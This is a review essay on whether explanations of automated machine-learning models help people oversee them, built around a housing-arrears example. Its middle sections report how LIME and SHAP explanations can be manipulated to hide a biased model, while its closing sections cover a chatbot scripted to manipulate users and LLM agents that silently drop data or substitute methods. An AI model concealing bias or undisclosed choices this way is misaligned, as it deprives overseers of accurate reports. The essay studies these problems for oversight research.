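| Average self-rated understanding | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight questions about it | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

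On average, the supervised group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After seeing their results, 63 percent of the supervised group and 72 percent of the online group lowered the ratings they had given after exploring the explanations. The online group ended up less confident than they had been before seeing any explanation.

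Everyone who took the test had seen explanations, so part of the fall may be a reaction to a bad mark. The questions were also hard, since most asked people to place the model's estimate within a 20-percentage-point band. Still, people who rate their understanding above the middle of the scale but do little better than guessing have probably overrated themselves.

Seeing the results lowered people's ratings, but answering the questions did not. Writing an explanation lowered the ratings of 48 percent of the supervised group but only 25 percent of the online group, who also spent less time on it. An approval form that asks a manager to describe the model in a paragraph may therefore do little to reduce false confidence unless somebody reads the paragraph and replies. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzles, explanations raised confidence without raising accuracy. CoAutoML's users may also have been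 overconfident, since their median confidence was 6 out of 7 although some of their models were poor.

Some of the overconfidence came from generalising. Participants who thought aloud built rules from a few borrowers, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed other inputs that had also mattered. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes the same habit of turning an explanation of one case into unsupported beliefs about the whole model. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared four kinds of explanation. People understood the stated content of the kinds they found easiest, including pictures of the decision boundary, but often got the unstated implications wrong. A designer who picks the display rated clearest may therefore pick one that people read too much into. For example, someone looking at the housing model's 40 percent line could easily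 assume that the model's mistakes lie near it.

An explanation with no content can also increase trust. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people to plan meals for their mother with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Ten got real explanations, ten got none, and ten got empty ones, such as that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Eight of the ten people given empty explanations agreed that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six of those given real ones and two of those given none.

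The empty explanations may have affected decisions too. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the instructions stated that the mother liked salad least. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. This evidence is suggestive at best, because with groups of ten a difference that large would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time, and everyone in the study had a background in IT.

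Another experiment suggests the opposite. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible explanations that did not reflect how an AI had judged whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. People who saw these explanations were less likely to follow the AI, and participants tended to rely on their own intuition. One possible reason is that people have opinions about songs but not about how an app should calculate calories. If so, an arrears officer would be harder to fool than a head of service who has never met the tenants.

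People also judge a model by whether its reasons look sensible. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image-classification experiment in which people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, whatever accuracy they had observed. These people had too little confidence in the system, but the result shows that the look of an explanation can outweigh a person's own experience of how often the system is right.

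Displays of model behaviour can give false confidence even to people trained in machine learning. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists and other machine-learning staff at a technology company a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had put four flaws into the data, such as three different labels for federal employees. Participants answered questions about the model using standard charts, some based on SHAP. They noticed the flaws in only 11 of 44 opportunities, even though any expression of confusion counted as noticing. Yet on average they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant wrote about a strange spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

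Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the names on the charts so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did and were no more likely to voice suspicion. Overall, about two thirds of participants leaned towards deploying it. This was partly reasonable, because the model was right about 90 percent of the time and some people explicitly relied on its performance figures. Still, an expert's approval of a model is weak evidence that its charts made sense.

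### In the explanation

A person can read an explanation correctly and still be wrong about the model, because most explanations are approximations. Suppose a lender's model gives lower scores to applicants of one nationality, most of whom live in the same few postcodes. A simplified description that mentions postcodes but not nationality might match the model's decisions for 95 of every 100 applicants. Anyone who checked the description against those decisions would find it accurate but would not learn that the model discriminates by nationality.

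Two papers from 2020 showed that explanations can make a biased model look fair. Lakkaraju and Bastani's *How do I fool you?* found that misleading explanations could persuade people with relevant expertise to trust a biased model. Slack and colleagues' *Fooling LIME and SHAP* showed that LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used explanation methods, can conceal a model's bias. Both methods run altered cases through the model, and many of those cases resemble no real applicant. The explanation therefore depends partly on the model's outputs for unrealistic cases, which can differ from its outputs for real people. Chromik and colleagues knew of this weakness but used SHAP because it is so common that non-experts are likely to encounter it.

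More recently, Rawal and colleagues (2026) showed that someone could also hide discriminatory inputs by exploiting the choice among equally accurate models, according to *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026).

All of this work involves deliberate deception, which is mainly a concern when an overseer buys a model from a supplier. An arrears officer's own AutoML tool can create similar false confidence by accident. If postcode carries nearly the same information as nationality, the search may drop the nationality column. The SHAP chart would then correctly show that the model uses postcode, and a head of service might conclude that nationality plays no part.

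A subgroup table would show the difference in treatment only if somebody had recorded the applicants' nationality, which offices sometimes avoid doing in the hope of being fair.

### In the automated search

False confidence can also come from the score at the top of the ranked list. Suppose an AutoML tool builds 100 models that are all truly 80 percent accurate and scores each of them on the same 200 cases. The standard error, which is the typical size of the luck in one score, is

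$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 percentage points. If the models' errors were independent, the best of the 100 would be about 2.5 standard errors above the average. It would score about 87 percent, although it is no better than the other 99.

Real models tend to get the same cases wrong, and a case that defeats every model gives none of them an advantage. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two models, $p$ their true accuracy and $n$ the number of cases, the expected top score among 100 models is roughly

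$$p + 2.5\sqrt{(1-\rho)\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images, compared with the 62 percent expected if their errors were independent. This implies a correlation of about 0.6, at which the luckiest of the 100 models would score about 84.5 percent, so luck would add 4.5 points instead of 7. Mania and colleagues also found high similarity among models from automated searches, but those models also worked with images, not spreadsheets.

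Testing the winner on new cases reveals the inflation. Its expected score there is 80 percent, because the luck that put it first does not carry over. The new test set needs to be large enough, since a score from another 200 cases would have a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 1.3 points for 1,000 cases. The new cases also can't be used to choose a model. If the officer tries the top 20 models on them and keeps the best, its score is again partly due to luck.

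*Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) gives the general reason for the inflation. If $m_i$ is the measured error of candidate $i$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min_i m_i\bigr] \le \min_i \mathbb{E}[m_i]$$

The lowest measured error is, on average, no higher than the true error of the best candidate, and usually lower. The paper therefore advises against reporting the winning model's cross-validated score as its performance.

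Some AutoML tools have produced badly inflated scores. *Just Add Data* (Tsamardinos, Charonyktakis and colleagues, 2022) compared several tools on 360 biological datasets. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). One popular tool, auto-sklearn, overestimated its own models' AUC by a median of 0.035. On 196 harder tasks, the median overestimate was 0.25, enough to make a model that does no better than guessing look moderately useful.

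Tsamardinos and colleagues make a competing tool, and their datasets often had few cases and very many columns, which makes inflation much worse. The housing file has thousands of rows and few columns, so inflation should be much lower there. The team also defined the harder tasks as those on which another method did badly on the test data, so some of these tasks may just have had an unlucky test half. They acknowledge that auto-sklearn's developers warn against relying on its internal estimates. A data scientist might know that warning, but an arrears officer probably would not.

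An inflated score does not necessarily mean that the tool chose a bad model. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) re-analysed many searches for the best settings, using separate test data to compare each search's final choice with its earlier leaders. In about 60 percent of the searches, the final choice was at least as good as any earlier leader. In about 10 percent, it was worse than the default or the first settings tried, even though the search's own score kept improving. These figures exclude the 38.5 percent of searches that had found almost no improvement.

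The same kind of luck affects public rankings of language models. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that selection inflated the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points on 14 benchmarks. On one of these, a set of 500 programming tasks, 13 of the 173 entries were too close to the top for the ranking to separate them. An AutoML tool's ranked list may also have a dozen models effectively tied for first, but an officer who sees them numbered 1 to 12 will probably take the order seriously.

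Testing a model on new rows can show that a good score was luck, but it often fails to reveal data leakage. Leakage occurs when a model learns from information that it will not have in real use, or from the rows meant to test it. The "payment plan agreed" column is an example of the first kind, and new rows from the same spreadsheet would contain it too. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) describes a version of the second kind, in which a tool chooses settings by their score on rows the model has already seen.

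Leakage has misled experienced researchers too. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan documented a case from political science in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023). Several papers had reported that complex models predicted civil wars much better than older statistical methods. Some of the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which let information from the test data into the training data. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than the older methods.

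One of the flaws that Kaur and colleagues planted also involved missing values. They replaced the ages of 10 percent of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data. Somebody filling in missing ages carelessly could easily do the same if the blanks belonged to high earners. The model learned to associate being 38 with a high income, so its predictions spiked at that age. Only four of the 11 participants remarked on the spike, even though one of the questions was about age and income.

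Leakage can make an explanation more convincing. A leaky model has a very high score and often relies mainly on one column, so its chart is simple, with one long bar. Anyone who does not know when staff fill in "payment plan agreed" would see the chart as evidence that the model had found the main cause of arrears.

Even when a tool reports accuracy correctly on clean data, the overseer may not see that it chose between equally accurate models. Suppose two housing models each get 140 of the 1,000 test tenants wrong. They share 100 of these errors, and each makes 40 that the other does not. Both are 86 percent accurate, yet they disagree about 80 tenants. One might rely mainly on rent as a share of income, and the other on how irregular a tenant's pay is. The tool ranks one of them first, perhaps because of chance differences in a few rows, and explains only that one. A head of service would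 then read that high rent relative to income leads to arrears, without learning that an equally accurate model relied mainly on irregular pay.

How much models with similar scores disagree depends on the tool that built them. Woźnica and colleagues ran two AutoML tools, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets and examined the models that scored nearly as well as the best. AutoGluon's models mostly agreed on which inputs mattered, while H2O's disagreed more about both the inputs and individual predictions. Part of this difference may come from the study's method, since the researchers limited H2O to 20 models and did not measure importance in the same way for every kind of model. Neither tool showed its users this disagreement.

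Partial dependence plots can also differ between models with nearly equal error. Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025), in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, used H2O on 35 datasets. For each dataset, they averaged the plots of all models whose error was within 5 percent of the lowest and drew an uncertainty band around the average. For 15 of the 29 datasets with more than one such model, less than 70 percent of the best model's curve fell inside the band.

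That figure is hard to interpret because the band shows uncertainty about the average curve, not the spread of the individual curves. The band tends to narrow as the number of models grows, so more of any single curve will fall outside it. With only two models, the band spans the gap between the two curves and so contains both. The study does show that the curves differ, but plotting all of them would show more fairly by how much.

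Anyone who can see the alternative models can pick one for its explanation rather than its predictive merit, which Woźnica and colleagues call "x-hacking". A manager who expects complaints could pick the model with the most respectable-looking chart. Zöller and colleagues' imaginary physician did something similar, with better motives, by rejecting the top-ranked model because it relied on the patient's sex. Choosing this way can be a good use of expert knowledge, but people who later see the chart should know that other models scored just as well and had different explanations.

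### In the layering

According to Chromik and colleagues, one cause of the illusion of explanatory depth is that people who can name the parts on the first level of a complex system often assume they understand how the whole system works, although they know little about the levels below. This applies directly to progressive disclosure, where the default layer shows only the first level. Someone who never opens the second may take the first as the whole answer, like the people who thought the E-meter's gauge took account of context.

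The upper layers can also offer nearly empty explanations. From "Based on rent, income and length of tenancy", a housing adviser learns which columns the model uses but not how it uses them. Someone who knows only this would score 1 out of 7 for understanding on Chromik and colleagues' scale. The online group rated their own understanding at 4.33 after seeing only a table of borrowers and predictions. A one-sentence reason may therefore satisfy people's curiosity when they should open the next layer.

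There is good evidence that showing everything also fails, because people skip it. The participants who missed most of the flaws planted by Kaur and colleagues had every chart, the data and a printed tutorial. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, people who saw a model's full architecture found it hard to understand and still felt that it lacked detail. A head of service with 30 charts on one screen will probably look for the accuracy figure and ignore the rest. Making the charts interactive does not solve the problem either. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) points out that interactive explanations give people access to more information but do not guarantee that they will understand it.

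None of this justifies leaving out the housing model's 90 missed tenants, which need only one line. A short screen may also create more false confidence than a crowded one, because a manager who reads it to the end may believe they have checked the model, while one who skims a crowded screen knows there was more to read. An experiment could test this by showing people the same faulty model in both formats and asking those who missed the fault how sure they were.

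## Which design changes make people check more carefully?

Showing the housing model's 90 missed tenants on the first screen helps only if someone reads that line and acts on it. Researchers have tried to get people to check more by making them think before they see the AI's answer, by making checks quicker, and by telling them where the AI is weak. None of the experiments below used an AutoML tool, and all involved single outputs, so applying their results to approving a whole model takes some inference.

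### Thinking first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick, habitual judgment. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with a simulated AI. Participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and chose a substitute with a similar flavour but less carbohydrate. In one design, they answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to press a button to see it. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and the reasons for it immediately.

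The analysis covered 199 people. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions because its list of ingredients left out the one with the most carbohydrate, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could catch the mistake.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
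| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy stayed about the same. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient roughly 72 percent of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, and 67 percent with forcing. In every 100 questions, forcing therefore gained about five correct answers where the AI was wrong and lost about four where it was right. This is worthwhile only when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

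The design with the button resembles progressive disclosure, but most layered interfaces show the answer by default and put only the reasons behind a button. This design also hid the answer, which gave people a chance to look at the meal first. The three forcing designs did not differ measurably from one another, so we can't tell from the experiment which is best. The experiment does count against Nielsen's advice to show an AI system's answer first, at least for users who could form a view of their own.

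Buçinca's participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system could be due to chance. These ratings don't clearly support the claim in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* that participants disliked the designs. The better evidence is that the people who did best when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system least. They may have resented the effort, or they may have trusted the AI less because they had noticed its mistakes.

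Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who got both ingredients right from 2 to 11 percent among those who scored high on need for cognition. Among the rest, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to replace, so they differed only on the full task. An office that relies on forcing may get most of the benefit from employees who already like to think things through.

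A 30-second wait before each of the housing model's 160 flags would add up to 80 minutes, and the same wait before each of its 1,000 predictions would take more than eight hours. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate such friction, but says that in routine decisions "users typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands".

Designs that force people to think don't give them new information. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that these designs still explain only the answer the machine recommends, which does little to help someone weigh the alternatives. For example, a housing adviser who has to decide before seeing the prediction "likely to fall behind" needs the tenant's payment history more than the SHAP values behind that prediction.

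Of the 22 studies of reliance on AI that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a protocol with several steps, which usually means that people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Most office software doesn't require this, so these studies may overstate how carefully people check AI answers at work.

### Extra work that did not help

Two results from 2026 suggest that requiring more effort doesn't necessarily make people check more carefully. One, *AI Watchdog* (2026), reports a preregistered experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. In the control group, people went along with 71.7 percent of the manipulative suggestions. Plain warnings that appeared as the manipulation happened cut this to 53.7 percent. When people also had to write a reply to each warning,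 the researchers detected no benefit over having no warnings.

With 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the written replies. Still, it shows that asking people to do extra work can add no noticeable benefit to a warning that already works. The researchers suggest that writing competed with reading for people's attention, though they did not measure attention.

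Manipulation is a different problem from an honest mistake, and the study scored only decisions made right after a manipulative message. It therefore can't show whether the warnings would also have put people off good advice. The software that triggered the warnings was also imperfect, matching the script 92 percent of the time when the researchers chose it from nine candidates but only about 80 percent during the study.

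The other failure concerned a biased AI in mental health emergencies. According to *AI Watchdog*, Vejandla and colleagues (2026) found that cognitive forcing did not reduce the effect of the AI's bias on people's decisions.

A change of wording worked in a similar setting. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased. This change requires no extra effort from the user. For the housing model, advisers would see "60 percent chance of missing rent" instead of "Phone this tenant".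 However, if advisers ignored the flag, they would also lose the benefit of a good prediction.

### Making the check cheaper

People may skip checks because the checks aren't worth their while. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain by it. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the answer much easier than working it out alone. A simple version of the choice is that people check when

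$$\Pr(\text{output is wrong}) \times \Pr(\text{check reveals it}) \times \text{benefit} > \text{cost of checking}$$

Of the 160 tenants the housing model flags, 50 (31 percent) are false alarms. Suppose checking every flag would reveal half of these, and a needless phone call wastes 20 minutes. Each check then saves about three minutes on average (0.31 × 0.5 × 20), so an adviser who cares only about time will do a one-minute check but skip a ten-minute one.

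Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes in which people had to find the real exit among four. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path did not measurably reduce overreliance in small or medium mazes, but it did in the largest ones, which were 50 squares wide and very tedious to solve unaided. In the second study, some people got the path as written directions ("left, up, right, up...") beside the maze. They accepted wrong answers more often than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as often as people who had no explanation. The directions contained the same information, but they took a lot of effort to follow.

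In an exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the mistake as obvious as possible. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The result has limited practical use because the software needed the mistake's location to colour the path, and a real model that could find its own mistakes so reliably would not need a person to check it.

People also responded to rewards. The 114 people in one study accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Few advisers get a bonus for catching an error, and the consequences of missing a tenant fall on the tenant and the housing office. Employers may therefore need to give advisers time to check during the working day, as well as change the screen.

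The maze experiments support the idea that explanations help when readers can check them. A reader can confirm that a maze solution is right by following the highlighted path to the exit and seeing that it crosses no walls. SHAP charts don't allow this kind of check, since a reader can agree with every bar and still not know whether the model is right that a tenant will pay.

Partial explanations put the two approaches in conflict because they deliberately leave some of the work to the reader. Sander de Jong and colleagues tested them in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone got a suggested answer, with a full explanation, a partial one or none. People accepted the most wrong suggestions with no explanation, fewer with a partial one, and the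 fewest with a full one. The interface should therefore show the full explanation when it is easy to check.

AutoML tools could offer some checks that take users very little effort. The software can count the blanks in a column, whatever the column means. For "payment plan agreed", a message such as "This column is filled in for 900 past tenants and for none of your current ones" would let an arrears officer recognise the leak in seconds. Nobody has tested whether officers would, but the check suits the housing office because it combines a fact the software can calculate with one the officer already knows.

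### Naming the weak spots

An interface can also state where the model fails. A behaviour description is a short statement of how an AI performs on a particular kind of case. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. For each task, a third worked without AI, a third saw a simulated AI's answers, and a third saw both the answers and behaviour descriptions such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

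Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of the five in one weak group and one of the five in the other. The descriptions appeared only on the ten cases from the weak groups.

People with descriptions were significantly more accurate on the reviews and the birds than people with no AI. They were not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without descriptions. Descriptions made no measurable difference to accuracy on the satellite images, which people classified correctly about 90 percent of the time without AI.

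The descriptions helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse on these than people with no AI, and adding the descriptions removed that disadvantage. The descriptions did not significantly change how much people trusted the AI or how helpful they found it, so a satisfaction survey would have missed their effect.

The descriptions were more disappointing for detecting fake reviews, where they did not significantly improve people's accuracy on the ten cases where the AI was weak. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right only 20 percent of the time on some kind of review, the opposite answer is right 80 percent of the time. Reversing the AI's answer on all ten weak cases would have got seven right. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably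 wrong. Telling people that the opposite answer is usually right for such reviews might have helped more than giving them the percentage.

Cabrera and colleagues recommend short descriptions that suggest an action and cover only common or serious failures, since people start to ignore constant alerts. For the housing model, a description might read, "The model misses 60 of the 80 tenants with irregular pay who fall behind. Review these tenants by hand."

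Unexpectedly, the descriptions also seemed to make people rely more on the AI for cases that had no description. This helped in the experiment because the AI was right on 95 percent of those cases. But in a real tool, people could take a missing warning to mean that the model is safe, even if nobody has tested it on that kind of case. A list of weak groups should therefore also name the groups that were too small to test. Real weak groups are also harder to find than the ones in the experiment, which the researchers chose themselves.

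Software can find some of these groups. Cabrera and colleagues point to a 2021 method by Hussein Mozannar and colleagues, which finds groups of similar cases around a model's failures and uses examples from them to teach people. Such examples could cover weak spots that nobody has yet described. Teaching takes time, so it suits advisers who will use a model for months better than a manager who will approve it once.

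### Lessons and documentation

Evidence from medicine suggests that a short lesson about machine learning would help less than a well-timed interruption, although it would take less work to provide because one lesson could serve for many models. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which teaching doctors about common errors of judgment improved their diagnoses less than making them take extra steps at the moment of decision. In the chatbot experiment, briefing people about manipulation beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance either.

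People may learn more from working with a particular model. In the experiment on behaviour descriptions, people who saw the descriptions gained about 0.6 percentage points of accuracy per case on the reviews and 0.3 on the birds. The finding was exploratory, but it suggests that a lesson for housing advisers should include practice on the cases of past tenants from the model's weak groups.

People see documentation when they choose or approve a model. A model card is a short document that states what a model is for and how well it performs. An interactive card also lets readers try the model on their own inputs. As with CoAutoML's test cases, this check is weak if people try only a few ordinary tenants, so the card could offer difficult cases first.

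### What to show first and what to ask

The table applies these findings to the screen where a head of service approves the housing model. The placements are inferences from experiments on other tasks, and nobody has tested them in an AutoML tool.

| Information | Where to put it | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed tenants and needless calls, as counts | Default layer | People with error counts answered more questions about trade-offs correctly | A third of answers were still wrong |
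| The two or three weakest groups, each with an action | Default layer | Behaviour descriptions sometimes helped people override wrong answers | People may trust the model too much for unlisted groups |
| A column that is blank for current tenants | Default layer, when the software finds one | People rejected wrong answers when the fault was obvious | The maze software already knew where the fault was |
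| SHAP values and partial dependence plots | Later layer | They are costly to check and rarely reveal an error by themselves | A domain expert may spot something odd in them |
| Algorithms and hyperparameters | Later layer | Domain experts had little use for them | A technical reviewer may need them |
| The model's answers on known cases | After the user has made a guess | Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance | Overall accuracy did not improve |

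The last row requires an action because people can easily skip reading. The interface could show the head of service a past tenant from the test data, have them guess whether the tenant fell behind and what the model will predict, and then reveal both answers. CoAutoML already does part of this by letting users write test cases, but it does not have them guess the model's answer before seeing it.

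Both questions are necessary because predicting the model's answer tests whether a person knows the rule, and only the true outcome shows whether the rule was right. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who were good at predicting the model's answers still missed its mistake. People should guess with a click rather than a written answer, because written replies failed in the chatbot experiment. The guessing should happen once, at approval, rather than before every prediction. Ten cases at 30 seconds each would take five minutes.

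Showing five tenants who fell behind and five who paid would be more likely to expose a miss than showing ten at random, but it would also make the model look worse than it is. The model would get about 26 percent of these cases wrong on average, compared with 14 percent of all tenants, so the screen should show the overall error counts immediately afterwards.

Having people guess first can also make those counts harder to skim. Before revealing them, the interface could display the question, "Of the 200 tenants who fell behind, how many do you think the model found?" A head of service who has seen "86 percent accurate" might guess 170. The answer is 110, and the difference may prompt a question that the accuracy figure alone would not. This idea comes from the design in which people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, but it hasn't been tested on a model's error counts. If it works,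 the office should ask for a new guess whenever the tool builds a new model, because the new model may miss different tenants.

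## What changes when a language-model agent builds the model?

Error counts are useful to a head of service only if they are right. When a language-model agent builds the housing model, it usually also cleans the data, produces the error counts and writes the summary that the head of service reads.

An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by running commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Auto-WEKA searched a fixed set of options, so anyone could look up the kinds of choice it might make. An agent writes new code for each job. If the arrears officer types "Help us find tenants who are about to fall behind", the agent has to decide exactly what to predict, clean the spreadsheet, write the code that trains and scores the model, and describe the result. It may do all of this differently if the officer asks again. CoAutoML also uses a language model to write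 code, but it limits this freedom by taking users through fixed stages.

Older tools also hid choices, such as filling in missing incomes with the median. But a given version of a tool applied the same rules for every user, so a manual could describe them and a data scientist could learn to expect them.

### Choices that can go unseen

An agent could make any of the following choices without the arrears officer noticing.

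| Step | What the agent might do | Effect on the housing model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Predict who will owe more than £500, not who will miss rent | If only 80 of 1,000 tenants owe that much, predicting "no" for everyone is 92% accurate |
| Rows | Drop the 150 test tenants with no recorded income | Accuracy rises from 86% to 89% |
| Columns | Count total late payments, not late payments per year | Six late payments in twelve years look worse than three in one year |
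| Metric | Report accuracy, not the share of arrears found | The screen shows 86%, not 55% |

In the second row, the model is assumed to get 46 of those 150 tenants wrong, and 94 of the other 850. Dropping the 150 raises the model's measured accuracy without changing any of its predictions.

Each of these choices could be defensible. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, argue that users should still be able to judge them, because dropping incomplete records changes which people an analysis describes, and changing the metric can change its conclusion. They also showed that automatic checks can miss such choices. They made 500 small changes to working software, each altering behavior described in the documentation, such as replacing a score for exact matches with a score for similar meaning. The software passed its existing tests after all 500 changes. Because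 the researchers had selected changes that would pass, the result shows that the problem is possible but doesn't measure how common it is.

Sun and colleagues also developed a way to group an agent's actions with the evidence for each. The grouping helped most of the eight language models they tested find decisions that a user should check. The study had no human participants, so it does not show whether an arrears officer could use the grouped actions.

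### Opposite trends from the same data

*Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when untrained people leave such choices to a chatbot. The 20 participants had no experience making charts with code or programs such as Excel. Each completed three tasks with ChatGPT, using data on either films or cars. One task was to show a film investor which genres tend to do better. The 60 sessions produced 178 charts.

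Two participants got almost identical line charts of film budgets and takings over the years, except that the trends were opposite. ChatGPT had averaged each year's figures in one session and added them up in the other, without disclosing either choice. Both charts can be correct. If ten films cost £50 million each in one year and thirty cost £30 million each in a later year, the average budget falls by 40 percent while total spending rises by 80 percent. A housing office that has taken over several estates could likewise see total arrears rise while the average tenant owes less.

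Lee and colleagues counted only three attempts to verify the data in 60 sessions, although several participants said they did not fully trust ChatGPT. Twenty-six sessions produced a chart that was hard or impossible to use, a factually wrong conclusion, or both. Participants wrote down 11 wrong conclusions, of which ten came from badly designed charts and none were copied from ChatGPT's text. A warning about the chatbot's written claims would therefore not have prevented these mistakes.

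The researchers then gave the same 60 opening requests to Gemini and Claude. Claude frequently left out data without disclosing it, including cars with a recorded horsepower of zero. Leaving those cars out is probably sensible, since the zeros are likely gaps in the records. But users who don't know about an omission can't judge whether it is harmful. These were the default models at the time, and newer ones may behave differently.

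Lee and colleagues recommend disclosing an analysis choice beside the chart or claim it affects. People who have left the analysis to software may not know which choices to ask about, so a general offer to explain the method doesn't help them much. On the housing screen, "89% accurate" would become "89% accurate, leaving out 150 tenants with no recorded income", so that readers see the omission that inflates the score.

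Disclosing every choice would bury the important ones, so the researchers would show only those that materially affect the result and let users open the rest. This is also progressive disclosure. Letting the agent decide which choices are material would be a mistake. Separate software could instead repeat the calculation with the obvious alternative, such as a total instead of an average, and show the choice by default whenever the answer changes. There is no evidence from users yet for either this idea or the researchers' recommendation.

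### A chat or a guide

People find it easier to build a model by chatting than by writing code. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management*, Yao, Zhang and Huang (2025) asked 15 people, most of whom knew Python, to build one model that classified images and another that judged whether text was positive or negative, once through a chat interface and once in a code notebook with AutoGluon. With the chat interface, 14 people completed the image task and all 15 completed the text task, compared with 11 and 10 in the notebook, and they took about half as long.

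The evidence that the chat interface produced better models is weaker. Yao and colleagues report an average accuracy of 93.34 percent, compared with 69.85 percent in the notebook. But they also give 93.34 percent as the share of participants who did better with the chat interface, so one of the figures may be a copying mistake. In addition, the default model for the text task had already been trained on the public dataset that the test sentences came from. If its training data included any of those sentences, its score would be too high.

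Two failures in the study are more relevant to oversight. One person asked the system to alter the training images with a small rotation, a change of colour and speckled noise. The system applied the rotation but otherwise used a simpler, standard procedure. Another person wanted the model to give more weight to rare cases, and the system could not write the code. An arrears officer might well make the second request, since tenants who fall behind are the rare cases. Someone who can't read code wouldn't know that the system had substituted a standard method unless the interface showed it.

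Detjen, Finster and colleagues (2026) propose structured guidance as an alternative to full automation in *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments*. Their mlguide tool advises people on the steps of a machine-learning project but leaves the design to them. They tested it on 18 beginners, most with technical training. After using it, participants drew up better overall plans but did not score significantly better on a quiz about specific choices of method. All of them had first worked without the tool, so practice may explain some of the improvement in the plans.

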